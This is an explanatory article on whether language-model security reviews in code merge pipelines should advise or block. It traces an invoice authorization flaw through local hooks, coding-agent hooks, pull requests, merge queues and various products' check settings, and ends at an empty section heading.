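# Blocking and Advisory AI Security Checks in Merge Pipelines

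## How a code change reaches the main branch, and what a check can do to it

A merge pipeline is the series of steps a code change goes through before it joins the main branch, the version of the program the whole team shares. Automated tests run, colleagues read the change, and many teams also run a security scanner. More recently, some teams have added language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read proposed changes and report security flaws. These teams have to decide whether the reports are advisory, meaning the author of the change may ignore them, or blocking, meaning they can stop the change from being merged.

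### From the developer's machine to the main branch

Suppose a company runs a billing website, and a developer there has the job of letting customers open a single invoice. She writes a new endpoint, which is an address on the server that answers one kind of request. When a customer's browser asks for `/invoices/1043`, the server sends back invoice 1043. The code is short:

```
@app.get("/invoices/<number>")
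@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return Invoice.find(number)
```

The second line rejects requests from anyone who has not logged in. The code never checks whether the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, so a customer who changes 1043 to 1044 in the address bar sees another company's invoice.

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this well-known mistake as *CWE-639*, "authorization bypass through user-controlled key". Many security engineers call it "insecure direct object reference", or IDOR. The entry's example is also an invoice lookup, where the web page lists only the customer's own invoices. Even a careful developer can therefore fail to consider that someone might skip the page and request a different invoice number.

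The developer works on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect anyone else's copy of the code. When the endpoint works, she commits her edits, which saves a snapshot of them with a short message, and then pushes the commit, which uploads it from her machine to the team's server. The change doesn't become part of the product until it reaches the main branch, which Martin Fowler (2024), in *Continuous Integration*, describes as the single shared branch that represents the current state of the product.

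To get code into the main branch, a developer opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes awaiting review and merging. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a place to discuss and review work before the work becomes part of the project. Reviewers mostly look at the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes.

Opening the pull request also triggers a server to build the program with the new code and run the team's tests. This is part of a practice called continuous integration, or CI. In Fowler's strict sense, CI means that everyone on a team merges their work into the shared code at least daily, and that an automated build with tests verifies each merge. Developers often use the term more loosely for the service that runs the build and the tests. Under Fowler's rule, a single failing test fails the whole build.

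The invoice change passes its tests, including one the developer wrote in which a customer logs in and opens her own invoice. A test in which one customer tries to open another's invoice would have failed, but a developer who thought of that test would probably have also written the code to check who owns the invoice.

Next a colleague reads the diff and approves it. He misses the flaw because the four lines look like a dozen other endpoints he has approved. The last step is the merge, which adds her commits to the main branch. Most teams restrict this step with branch protection, server settings that block a merge until certain conditions are met. The conditions in GitHub's *About protected branches* include a number of human approvals and a list of required status checks, which are checks that must pass before a pull request can merge. What counts as passing, and who is exempt, depends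 on the product and its settings. A team with many changes a day may add a merge queue, a service that tests approved pull requests together with those ahead of them and merges them in order.

The build succeeded, the tests passed, and a person approved the change, but the main branch now contains an endpoint that lets any customer see any other customer's bills.

### Rule-based scanners and model review

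Teams have long used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to catch security flaws before a merge. MITRE describes a typical scanner as building a model of how data and control move through the program, then searching for risky patterns that connect a source, where input comes in, to a sink, where the data reaches a database or some other component. A textbook example is SQL injection, where a website pastes the text from a search box into a database command and a visitor types in text that changes the command. Text from outside must never alter a database command in any application, so somebody can write that rule once for a programming language and everyone can use it.

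The invoice endpoint breaks no such rule. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compares the two flaws in an imaginary application where one endpoint has an injection, another has an unguarded invoice lookup, and both sit behind the same login check. The injection is a flow of data that a tool can trace. The invoice flaw is a missing relation, which the paper writes as permitted(*u*, *r*): may user *u* act on resource *r*? The answer depends on the application, and the same invoice code would be correct in one where all users share all invoices. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, a 2026 audit of AI agent software, makes the stronger claim that vulnerable code of this kind is indistinguishable from correct code until an auditor supplies the intent behind it.

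A rule could flag every lookup by number that has no owner check beside it, but the check may be somewhere else. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where applications keep such checks, including a permission test deep inside another function and a guard attached three files away. Other lookups need no check because the data is open to everyone by design, and MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry on missing authorization, warns that a tool that looks for absent checks may raise false alarms on them. That entry rates static analysis as "limited" against missing authorization. The entry for the invoice flaw rates it "high", but when Duarte and colleagues ran two widely used scanners on real access-control flaws, the scanners found none.

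In a model review, a program gives a language model the diff, usually with the pull request's title and description, and sometimes lets it open other files in the repository. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's output in a security review as a verdict and, if there are problems to report, one or more findings. The verdict is the overall decision on the pull request, such as approve, comment or block. A finding is one problem, usually with a location and a severity.

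A good review of the invoice change might go like this. The diff shows only a lookup by number. The model opens the file that defines an invoice and finds a field for the customer it belongs to. It opens two older endpoints, for receipts and contracts, and both compare that field with the logged-in customer. Invoices are evidently private in this application, and the new endpoint lacks the comparison. The model returns one high-severity finding, on the fourth line, that any logged-in customer can read any invoice. The diff contained no evidence about who owns what, so a model that saw only those four lines would have had to guess from the word "invoice".

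That ability to reason about something missing is the main attraction. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026), a post about its model-based security tool, argues that the hardest vulnerabilities arise where code appears to enforce a check that doesn't guarantee what the system relies on. OpenAI has a product to promote, but the academic work on access control suggests the same thing.

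But a model can also mistake an ineffective check in the code for a working one. Yang and colleagues describe a business-intelligence platform in which any user could delete another user's access token, a credential that programs use to log in. The code called a permission function to determine whether the caller could delete the token, but it described the token using the caller's own identity, so the function always allowed the deletion. A model that reviewed this code reported no flaw, and when the researchers asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the ineffective check.

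The other weakness is that the output varies, which matters a good deal for a check that can stop a merge. A rule-based scanner gives the same result for the same code and rules. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran models five times on the same small applications with the same instructions. When a model found a flaw that a conventional scanner also reported, it usually found it every time, but many of its additional findings appeared in one run and not the next. Snyk sells the scanner used for comparison, and the researchers describe their results as measuring agreement, not accuracy. The instability is not in much doubt, since *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model it tested gave consistent results over three identical runs, and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) records verdicts that changed when the same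 model was given the same input again.

A review might therefore catch the flaw in the invoice change on Monday and miss it on Tuesday, even if nobody edited the code in between. A developer who dislikes a verdict can also sometimes get a more favorable one by running the check again.

### The same finding as advice and as a block

An advisory check shows its result but cannot stop a merge. A failed blocking check stops the merge until somebody fixes the problem, dismisses the finding or overrides the check. Both kinds of check can use the same model and report findings in the same words.

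In the advisory version, the model's comment appears beside the fourth line of the diff. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends roughly this form, with findings presented as proposals instead of verdicts, each tied to a place in the diff and given a brief reason. The developer may read the comment, see that it is right, and change the last line to `Invoice.find(number, owner=current_customer)`. But she may be in a hurry, her colleague has approved the change, the model's last few comments were trivial, and the check does not block the merge. If she merges without making the fix, the flaw enters the main branch even though the model correctly flagged it.

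With a blocking check, the merge button does not work. She reads the finding because she has to, makes the one-line fix and pushes again. The model reviews the new version and finds nothing, and the change merges a little later than she planned.

The same four lines could instead belong to an internal tool for the company's accounts department, where every member of staff with a login is supposed to see every invoice. The model may well return the same finding, which would now be wrong. If the check is advisory, the developer spends a minute reading the finding, but if it is blocking, it holds up a sound change until she persuades someone to let it through or adds an owner check that breaks the tool. This is a false block, meaning a block on a change that contains no problem worth stopping it for. Running the review again does not reliably prevent one. In one of the test applications that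 Tal and colleagues used, every model run reported an SQL injection in a function that printed the command but never sent it to a database.

The opposite error is a missed vulnerability. The model reads the billing website's endpoint and reports no finding, and the change merges whether the check is advisory or blocking. Making a check blocking does not improve what it finds. Blocking prevents harm only when a finding is right and the author would otherwise have ignored it, and it causes a delay every time a finding is wrong. Much of the argument over blocking is about how often each of these happens, which is an empirical question.

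A check can also block an unsafe change for the wrong reason. Suppose the model blocks the invoice change because the endpoint sets no limit on requests per minute. The developer adds a limit and the check passes, but customers can still read each other's bills, at a slower rate. Someone counting only verdicts would have scored that block as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore use the term "attributable block" only when the stated reason is the vulnerability that makes the change unsafe and evidence from the code supports it.

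### From silent logging to a hard block

A check can advise or block to different degrees, so teams have several settings to choose from. The table shows what happens to the invoice change under five of them, assuming the model has found the missing owner check.

| Setting | What the developer sees | What she needs in order to merge the flaw anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | Nothing; the finding goes into a record for the security team | Nothing extra |
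| Comment | The finding, beside the line | Nothing extra |
| Withheld approval | The finding, and no approval from the model | Approval from a person |
| Block with an easy override | The finding, and a merge button that does not work | A deliberate override, perhaps with a written reason |
| Hard block | The finding, and a merge button that does not work | A change to the rules themselves |

Silent logging lets a team see what a check would have stopped before it stops anything. Semgrep, which makes a rule-based scanner, says in the documentation for an older version of its policies that the default rules start in a monitoring mode, and a team moves them to commenting or blocking as it gains confidence in them.

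The effect of withholding a model's approval depends heavily on whether that approval can replace a person's. If it can, withholding it sends the change to a human reviewer who would not otherwise have looked at it. If every change needs human approval anyway, withholding the model's approval does little more than a comment would.

One check can also fall at several points on the scale, depending on the severity of the finding. A team may let minor findings appear as comments while serious ones block the merge. The lowest severity that blocks is the severity threshold. Other software tools also separate a rule from how strictly it is enforced. HashiCorp's *Enforcement levels* describes a tool for enforcing company policies that has three grades (advisory, soft mandatory and hard mandatory). The tool stores the grade outside the rule, so the same rule can warn in one place and block in another.

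The soft-mandatory grade corresponds to a block with an easy override. The developer can still get her change through, but HashiCorp points out that someone must explicitly overrule the failed check and cannot later deny having done so. If the check had only left a comment, the developer could have merged the invoice endpoint without ever reading the warning.

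## Where in the pipeline a model can review a change

A model could have reviewed the invoice endpoint at several points before the merge: on the developer's machine, inside a coding agent's session if an agent wrote the code, when the pull request opened, after each later push, and in the merge queue. Flaws found early are easy to fix, because the developer still remembers the code and nobody is waiting for it. But early reviews are the easiest to skip, so a team that wants to keep flaws from being merged, whatever its developers do, has to run the check on its server.

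### On the developer's machine

Most teams record and share their commits with Git, a program that can run scripts the team chooses, called hooks, at certain moments. The pre-commit hook runs when the developer makes a commit, before she types the message, and Git abandons the commit if the script reports a failure. The pre-push hook can stop an upload in the same way. A model review in either hook might stop the invoice endpoint before it leaves her laptop.

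A developer can skip the pre-commit hook by typing `git commit --no-verify`, an official option documented in Git's manual. Some of their colleagues may not have the hook at all, since Git doesn't copy hooks when someone clones a repository. Git's handbook recommends enforcing policies on the server.

A local hook can't enforce a review, because the developer controls the machine it runs on. She can edit the script, delete it, or commit from another computer. The server receives the same commit whether or not the hook ran, so a team can ask for local reviews but can't tell whether they happened. In *about git hooks*, a post to Git's mailing list, carlson (2020) recommended a hook on the server, or CI combined with code review, and added that most organizations work that way. A server hook can reject a push, and the developer can't skip it with a command-line option. But her push has to wait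 until the script finishes, even when she only wants to save unfinished work to her own branch, so a server hook is a poor place for a slow review.

Developers commit often, so they will soon remove a hook that delays every commit by minutes. In *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann describes complaints at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, about waiting a couple of minutes for a model review and then having to go through another round. Cloudflare now supplies linters, small rule-based checkers that answer in milliseconds, for coding rules that a program can check mechanically. It also lets engineers run the model reviewer from their own terminals. A linter can't catch the invoice flaw, so of the two, only the optional model review could.

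Several companies have a command that lets developers ask a model to review a change before they push or commit it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many OpenAI engineers run `/review` before pushing, and that it often catches problems before they reach GitHub. Anthropic has a similar command for its coding agent, Claude Code, and its *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* recommends running the command before committing significant changes.

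A local review reads the developer's files as they are when it runs. The `/code-review` command in Anthropic's *Code Review* covers the commits on her branch that she hasn't pushed, plus any uncommitted edits. It can't use a pull request's description or discussion, because there is no pull request yet.

A change that passes a local review can still be flagged later. Anthropic's local command ignores `REVIEW.md`, the file where a team tells the pull request reviewer what to flag and how severely. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a local command that uses the same agents and prompts as the server version. This removes that difference, but the same model can still give different findings on two runs.

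### Inside a coding agent's session

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's behalf. The developer might have asked one to add a feature that lets customers open a single invoice, and received the four flawed lines a minute later. The agent works inside an ordinary program that can also run its own hooks, separate from Git's, for example after each edit or before each command.

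Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes a plugin that reviews the agent's work at three depths. After each edit, the plugin searches the new text for risky patterns, such as a function that runs arbitrary code, without calling a model. When the agent finishes responding, the plugin sends all the changes to a separate model call that has no memory of the conversation and is instructed only to find problems. Anthropic lists insecure direct object references among the flaws this second review catches, so the invoice endpoint is the kind of code it should flag. The third review runs when the agent commits or pushes, and it also reads related files, such as the code that calls the changed functions.

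The model reviews run in the background, so the developer doesn't wait for them, and the plugin never blocks a commit. The agent receives the findings and fixes them in the same session. Anthropic limits an end-of-response review to 30 changed files and allows at most 20 commit or push reviews an hour.

Other hooks can block a command before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. An administrator could write one that intercepts `git push`, has a model review the changes, and refuses the push if the model reports a serious flaw. The hook receives the full text of the command, so it could also refuse any commit command that contains `--no-verify`. The default time limit is 30 seconds for a hook that asks a model one question, 60 seconds for one that starts a second agent to read files, and ten minutes for one that runs a script. An agent can wait ten minutes for a push without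 much harm, though that is a long wait for a person.

Central management can stop developers from switching a hook off. Anthropic lets administrators install hooks that developers cannot disable in their own settings. Administrators can also block all other hooks. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has equivalent "policy hooks" that users cannot modify, but only in its command-line version. When Copilot runs in the cloud, it loads its hooks from the repository. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, the Cursor code editor copies an organization's hooks to its members' machines every thirty minutes, and on the enterprise plan Cursor's cloud agents run them too. The cloud agents don't support hooks that prompt a model directly, so a script would have to call the model to review a change.

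A managed hook can therefore make review compulsory for an agent, which no local hook can do for a person. However, Anthropic describes the filter that determines which commands trigger a hook as best-effort, and recommends its separate permission system for hard rules. A filter that matches `git push` would presumably miss a push inside a script with another name.

The larger gap is that the hook covers only the agent. The developer can push the agent's code herself from her own terminal. Anthropic's plugin doesn't review commits that people make from their own shell, and nothing in the resulting pull request would show that the review never happened. A company that has agents write most of its code may find managed hooks well worth using, but it still needs a check on the server.

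### When the pull request opens

Once the developer opens a pull request, the server can start the review automatically. The model can now read the change, the discussion on the pull request, and often the rest of the repository. Trębacz and colleagues found that reviewing only the diff is fastest but often misses context. When they gave the model access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

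This is also the first point where a review can block the merge, if the team makes it a required status check. A developer can't turn off a required check with an option on her laptop. If the check isn't required, she can merge before the review finishes, or without any review if her team starts them only on request.

A few minutes' delay matters much less here than at a commit, because the change is usually waiting for a person anyway. At Cloudflare, the median wait for a first human review was often hours long. The company's model reviewer completed 131,246 reviews between March 10 and April 9, 2026, with a median time of 3 minutes 39 seconds. One review in a hundred took longer than 10 minutes 21 seconds. Reviews cost $1.19 on average.

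Anthropic sells a much slower and more expensive review. In August 2026 its documentation gave an average of 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per review. Several agents look for different kinds of problems in the context of the whole codebase, and another step checks each suspected problem against what the code does.

These prices aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's is what a customer pays, while Cloudflare's covers model usage in a system its own engineers built and records no cost for one model that runs on its own platform. Cloudflare also saves money on small changes, but this explains only a little of the gap, since its full reviews, with seven or more agents, still cost $1.68 on average. The figures don't come from a common test of accuracy, so they don't show whether the more expensive review finds more flaws.

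To save money, Cloudflare normally runs only two agents on a change of ten lines or fewer, a general reviewer and a coordinator that makes the final decision. The specialist security reviewer runs in the full tier, for changes that are large or touch files whose paths sound related to security. The four lines of the invoice endpoint, in a file called something like `invoices.py`, would on their own get the two-agent review. Size is a reasonable guide to how much there is to read, but a small change can still be insecure because it leaves out an owner check.

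### After each later push

Suppose the review catches the missing owner check and the developer fixes it. A colleague then asks for a PDF download of the invoice, so the developer adds a second endpoint, again without an owner check, and pushes it to the same pull request. If the model only reviews pull requests when they are opened, it won't review the new endpoint.

Anthropic's service can review a pull request once when it opens, after every push, or on request. Reviewing every push covers changes made after the pull request opens, but multiplies the cost. At Cloudflare, where the reviewer runs again as engineers push fixes, the average pull request gets 2.7 reviews at $1.19 each, for a total of about $3.21. The table applies the same number of reviews to Anthropic's price, assuming a repeat review costs as much as the first.

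| | One review per pull request | A review of every push (2.7 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's average | $1.19 | $3.21 |
| Anthropic's stated average | $15 to $25 | $40.50 to $67.50 |

A team with 1,000 pull requests a month would pay about $3,200 at Cloudflare's cost, or $40,500 to $67,500 at Anthropic's price. The Cloudflare figure is small compared with the salaries of the people who write that much code, but the Anthropic figure is large enough that a team might reasonably save the review for risky changes, or wait to run it until the author thinks the change is finished.

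A developer who waits through three rounds of review spends about eleven minutes at Cloudflare's median time and an hour at Anthropic's average. If she keeps working and pushes again during a review, some of the findings may refer to lines that no longer exist.

A repeat review can build on the previous one. Cloudflare gives the coordinator its previous comment and the status of each earlier finding, and requires it to report any unfixed findings again. This should make it harder for a flaw to disappear from the results because the second run missed it. A model can also usually find something new to criticize in code it has already reviewed. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to hold back new minor findings after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone".

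### In the merge queue

Two pull requests can each pass their tests and still break the program when both merge. One might rename a function while the other adds a call to it under the old name. Merge queues are designed to catch these failures.

Suppose three approved changes to the billing website join a queue in this order: a tax correction, the invoice endpoint and a new logo. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the process:

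1. GitHub creates a temporary branch that contains the current main branch plus the tax correction. It creates a second with the tax correction and the invoice endpoint, and a third with all three changes.
2. For each branch, GitHub sends an event named `merge_group`, which asks the team's CI service to run the required checks on the combined code.
3. If the checks pass, GitHub merges the changes in order.
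4. If the invoice endpoint fails, GitHub removes it from the queue, rebuilds the logo's branch without it, and runs the logo's checks again.

Each combination is a new commit with its own identifier, and GitHub (2022) specifies that the checks must report their results on that commit, so a pass on the original pull request doesn't carry over. The hosting service GitLab has a similar feature that runs up to 20 of these combined tests in parallel by default (GitLab, *Merge trains*).

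A model that reviewed the combined commit could find flaws that were undetectable in any earlier review. For example, the new endpoint might rely on `Invoice.find` to check who owns the invoice, while a colleague's pull request moves that check out of `Invoice.find` and into each existing endpoint. Each pull request is safe on its own, but merging both leaves the new endpoint open to every customer. Unless somebody wrote a test for it, only a reviewer who looks at both changes will notice.

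Semgrep, however, says that using its scanner to check the changes again in the queue isn't meaningful, because they are already approved, and that scanning the whole repository would take too long. The example above suggests that a second check would sometimes be worthwhile. But such collisions are probably rare, and a slow or inconsistent check does more damage in a queue than anywhere else in the pipeline.

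The delay also affects other people. If the first of 20 changes in a GitLab queue fails, GitLab restarts the checks for the other 19. If a model review is one of those checks, the 19 new reviews would cost about $23 at Cloudflare's average and $285 to $475 at Anthropic's price. If each review takes 20 minutes, everyone behind the failure also waits another 20 minutes. On GitHub, moving an urgent fix to the front of the queue has a similar effect, because GitHub has to rebuild every combination already in progress.

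Inconsistent verdicts make those restarts more frequent. Suppose a model wrongly fails a sound change in 2% of runs, and that the runs are independent. In a queue of 20 sound changes, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. After the restart, the model reviews the changes behind the failed one again and may fail them too, even if they all passed the same review an hour earlier. GitLab doesn't let anyone retry a failed run after the queue has dropped the change, so the author has to join the queue again. However, a team can set an unreliable job to retry automatically before it counts as a failure.

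One of GitHub's options for handling unreliable tests could let real flaws through. It lets a team keep a change that failed its checks in a group as long as the last change in the group passes. This makes sense for tests, because the last combination contains all the code, so a pass means that everything works together. A model review, however, may read only the newest change. If the model correctly fails a change to an invoice endpoint and then passes a logo change queued behind it, GitHub can merge both.

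An advisory comment is of little use once a change is in the merge queue. In GitLab, a new comment thread doesn't stop a queued change from merging, even if the project normally requires authors to resolve every thread. A review that starts when the pull request opens but finishes after the change is queued can therefore post a correct warning without stopping the merge.

The queue can also get stuck on a check that never runs. If a team requires a model review but has set it to start only on pull requests, the `merge_group` event doesn't trigger it, and the queue keeps waiting for a result on the combined commit. After a time limit that the team sets, GitHub assumes the check has failed. GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue* lists such a timeout among the reasons for removing a pull request from the queue, so a pull request can be removed even when nothing is wrong with it.

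Semgrep's customers run into this problem when they require its managed scans, which don't run in merge queues. Semgrep suggests requiring the real scan on the pull request and, in the queue, only a placeholder job that prints a message and always passes. Anthropic lists no merge queue trigger for its review service, so a team that required its check there would probably need a placeholder too. With a placeholder, each change is checked only before it joins the others in the queue, so the check can't catch problems that arise only when they are combined. For most teams, it still seems sensible to run the model review on the pull request and fast, repeatable tests in the queue.

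The table compares the five positions. The waits are rough judgments based on the figures above.

| Position | What the model can see | Tolerable wait | What it can stop | How people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Local files, including uncommitted edits, but no pull request discussion | Seconds for a hook, minutes for a command | A commit or push from that machine | Use `--no-verify`, remove the hook, or never run the command |
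| Coding agent's session | The agent's changes and often related files | Minutes, usually in the background | The agent's next command | Work outside the agent; users cannot disable a centrally managed hook |
| Opened pull request | The diff, description and comments, and often the whole repository | Minutes, or longer if a human review is pending | The merge, if the team requires the check | Merge before it finishes, if the team doesn't require it |
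| Later push | The updated pull request and sometimes the earlier findings | Minutes per round | The merge, if the team requires the check | Choose a trigger that reviews only once |
| Merge queue | The change combined with those ahead of it | About as long as the tests take | The merge of the combined commit | Use a placeholder check, or merge directly if the rules allow it |

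## How a finding becomes a block, and what products do by default

A finding blocks a merge only if a program turns it into a signal that GitHub or GitLab recognizes and a repository rule makes the merge depend on that signal. The signal can be a failed check, an unresolved comment, a review that requests changes, or a security alert. Without that rule, a pull request can show a red cross for a serious flaw and still merge.

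### Check conclusions

On GitHub, a program that reviews a pull request usually reports through a check run, an entry in the list of checks near the merge button. GitHub's *Status checks* lists eight possible conclusions for a finished check run. An administrator can require the check, but any one of three of these conclusions satisfies the requirement, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*.

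| Conclusion | Meaning | Satisfies a required check? |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The check finished and reported a pass | Yes |
| Neutral | The check finished and reported neither a pass nor a failure | Yes |
| Skipped | The check did not run | Yes |
| Failure | The check finished and reported a failure | No |
| Timed out, cancelled or stale | The check ran out of time, or somebody or something stopped it | No |
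| Action required | Someone has to do something before the check can pass | No |
| None yet | The check has not started or is still running | No, so the merge waits |

The neutral conclusion causes the most confusion. If a model finds the missing owner check in the invoice endpoint but its pipeline check ends neutral, the requirement is satisfied and the developer can merge.

The effect of skipping a required check depends on whether GitHub skips a whole workflow or only a job inside it. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a workflow is a file that describes one or more jobs. Suppose a team wants a required model review to run only when a pull request changes the `billing` folder. If the team puts that condition on the workflow, GitHub never starts the workflow for other pull requests, so the required check stays pending and they can't merge. If the team puts the condition on the job,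 GitHub marks the skipped job as a success and those pull requests can merge.

GitHub also skips a job when a job it depends on fails. To save money, a team might start the model review only after the build succeeds. If the build fails, GitHub skips the review, and the required review may no longer block the merge. Unless the build is also a required check, a change can then merge with a broken build and no review.

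A required check must pass on the latest commit, so a pass from before the developer added the PDF endpoint doesn't cover the new code. Anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can set the state of any status check, so a developer could report a pass under the reviewer's name. An administrator can prevent this by requiring the result to come from a specific GitHub App, the registered identity a reviewing service uses to connect to GitHub.

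### Checks that pass despite a finding

Some products report a check conclusion that can't block a merge. The check for Claude Code Review, Anthropic's pull request reviewer, always ends neutral, whether the review finds several serious bugs, finds none, crashes, or times out. Making this check required therefore ensures only that the review has ended before the merge.

Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, offers a code reviewer that reports its result as a check. Sentry's *Code Review* lists the result as success when the model finds no errors, neutral when it finds some, and error when the service fails. If a team required this check, a change with a predicted bug could merge, while an outage at Sentry would block even changes with no bugs. However, the FAQ in Sentry's documentation lists the result during an outage as neutral. Sentry recommends keeping the check optional, partly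 because of outages and partly because it might later let individual users opt out of reviews. It is removing the feature on December 8, 2026.

A check can also report on the reviewing program instead of the code. GitHub Code Quality, which looks for reliability and maintainability problems, fails its check when the scan can't run, for example because the team has used up its budget for CI minutes. GitHub uses a separate branch rule to block merges based on what the scan finds. CodeRabbit, which sells model reviews, can report success for an incomplete review. If its program can't post a blocking finding, the status stays successful, with a description of what happened beside it, unless the team has set it to fail in such cases.

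Aikido's *PR Gating Overview* describes an option, "Always make the PR check green", that runs every scan and reports success regardless of the findings. Aikido, whose scans are mostly rule-based, suggests the option for teams that want to see their findings before enforcing anything.

A developer can't tell from the color of the check which of these cases applies. A team can find out what its setup does by opening a pull request with a deliberate flaw, waiting for the model to report it, and seeing whether the merge button still works.

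### A script that fails the build

A team can build a block out of a neutral check by adding a job of its own. Anthropic documents this for Claude Code Review, which sorts its findings into three severities. An "Important" finding is a bug that the author should fix before merging, a "Nit" is a minor issue, and a "Pre-existing" finding is a bug that was already in the codebase. The last line of the check's detailed text contains the number of each in a form that a program can read. For the invoice change it might be:

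```
{"normal": 1, "nit": 0, "pre_existing": 0}
```

The label `normal` is a little misleading, because it counts the Important findings. The team's script needs to extract that number and fail if it is above zero:

```
if [ "$important" -gt 0 ]; then
  exit 1
fi
```

Ending with `exit 1` tells the CI service that the job failed. Suppose the team names the job `security-gate` and makes it a required check. The invoice change then goes through these steps:

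1. The developer opens the pull request. Claude Code Review starts, and so does `security-gate`, which waits for the review to end.
2. About 20 minutes later, the model reports the missing owner check as an Important finding. Its own check ends neutral.
3. The script looks up the review of the latest commit, reads a count of one, and fails. The merge button stops working.
4. The developer adds the owner comparison and pushes. The model reviews the new commit and reports no Important findings, so `security-gate` passes and she can merge.

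The last step works only if the team has set the service to review every push. Otherwise the script has nothing to read until someone requests a review by commenting `@claude review`. The "Re-run" button in GitHub's list of checks doesn't start a new review.

The script also has to distinguish a count of zero from a missing count. When a review crashes, Anthropic's service posts no findings, and a carelessly written script could treat that as zero and pass a change that no model has reviewed. In a merge queue, the team can add a condition that skips the job and use the skipped job as the placeholder, since GitHub reports it as a success.

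A more basic limitation is that the counts don't separate security flaws from other bugs. Claude Code Review looks for many kinds of errors, so this script would also block a change that rounds a total incorrectly. A team that wants to block only on security can redefine "Important" in `REVIEW.md`, its file of instructions for the reviewer. Two lines in Anthropic's sample file fit the invoice flaw well. One classifies database queries as Important if they don't limit whose data they return, and the other asks for a check that each query is restricted to the caller's own organization.

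If the model wrongly reports the same finding on the accounts department's internal tool, the developer has no button to dismiss it. Clicking the thumbs-down beside the comment doesn't affect the pull request, and the model doesn't respond to replies. Her best option is to add the missing fact to `REVIEW.md`, which is that every employee may read every invoice.

Some products fail a check themselves, so the team doesn't need a script. When Sourcery's model reviewer finds a security problem in the diff, it posts a blocking comment, and its check stays failed until someone resolves that comment. According to Sourcery's *Security and pull request checks*, this stops the merge only if the team requires the check. The check also covers everything else a Sourcery review can block on, so a team can't require the security part alone. Another reviewer, Qodex, reports an advisory check unless the team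 chooses to block on verified findings above a certain severity (Qodex's *Check Run and merge gating*).

### Unresolved conversations

A model's comment on a line of code starts a conversation that people can reply to and mark as resolved. GitHub and GitLab each offer a rule that blocks a merge until every conversation is resolved. GitHub says Copilot's comments behave like comments from people, so under this rule an unresolved Copilot comment can block a merge, even though Copilot has no blocking setting of its own.

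The developer can satisfy the rule by clicking "Resolve conversation" without changing any code. For the invoice endpoint, having to click might be enough to make her read the comment.

It also ignores severity, so a suggestion to rename a variable blocks the merge just as the missing owner check does. When Copilot reviews a later push, it may repeat a comment that the developer has already resolved, and she then has to resolve it again.

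GitLab has received opposite complaints about its own assistant, Duo. GitLab's *MR Code review*, a feature request last edited in February 2026, describes teams that want to require answers to human comments but treat Duo's as advice, a distinction the rule can't make. GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* argues for a stronger mechanism because users could resolve Duo's conversations and ignore the feedback, and nothing verified that they had addressed it.

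The rule that threads must be resolved before merging may matter most for GitLab's newer Security Review Flow, which uses a model to review code for flaws such as broken authorization. GitLab's *Security Review Flow* describes the output as comment threads with a severity rating and, where possible, a suggested fix. InfoQ (2026) reports that the flow never approves a pull request and leaves the final decision to a person. Because the findings are threads, the rule should also block a merge until they are resolved, in projects that use it.

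### Reviews that request changes

A reviewer on GitHub can comment, approve, or request changes. A comment does not affect whether the pull request can merge. If the branch rules require approving reviews, a request for changes blocks merging until the reviewer approves or somebody dismisses the review. WordPress VIP, a hosting company whose code analysis bot leaves such reviews, notes that any user with write access can dismiss one.

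CodeRabbit can request changes if a team turns on a feature called Automatic Approvals. By default, every finding that calls for action then blocks, but the team can limit this to findings of Major or Critical severity, or to Critical ones alone. With the feature on, the invoice change would go like this:

1. CodeRabbit's model reviews the first commit and rates the missing owner check as, say, Critical. CodeRabbit submits a review that requests changes, and GitHub blocks the merge.
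2. The developer adds the owner comparison and pushes.
3. The model reviews the new commit. CodeRabbit resolves its old conversation if the change has fixed the problem.
4. CodeRabbit checks that nobody has pushed again in the meantime, and then approves. The block ends, though the team's other merge requirements still apply.

Unlike the rule about conversations, this process normally rechecks the code before the block ends. By default, however, a pull request's author can post `@coderabbitai resolve`, which resolves all of CodeRabbit's conversations and can lead to an approval without a completed review of the latest commit. This is convenient for the accounts department's tool, where the finding is wrong, but on the billing website it would let the developer merge the flaw. A team that wants to enforce the block should therefore stop authors from using the command on their own pull requests.

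The setting that lets CodeRabbit block a merge also lets it approve one, and its approval can count toward the approvals the repository requires. A team that only wanted a stricter check might unintentionally let a model's approval replace a human reviewer's.

GitLab has a beta setting, off by default, that lets Duo approve merge requests or request changes. Duo's approval doesn't count toward the required number. According to GitLab's *Code Review Flow*, Duo's request for changes has the same effect as a person's, so it blocks a merge only in projects where a person's request would. The block lasts until Duo approves in a later review or a user bypasses it.

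Duo requests changes whenever it finds something to comment on, however minor, which makes the setting much stricter than CodeRabbit's, which is limited to Critical findings. But if the developer replies in the thread explaining why the code is correct, Duo accepts the explanation and doesn't raise the point again. This would help with the accounts department's tool, but a confident and mistaken explanation could presumably also remove a real finding.

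Copilot's settings include no equivalent. An administrator can let it approve pull requests, but GitHub documents no option for it to request changes.

### Code-scanning rules

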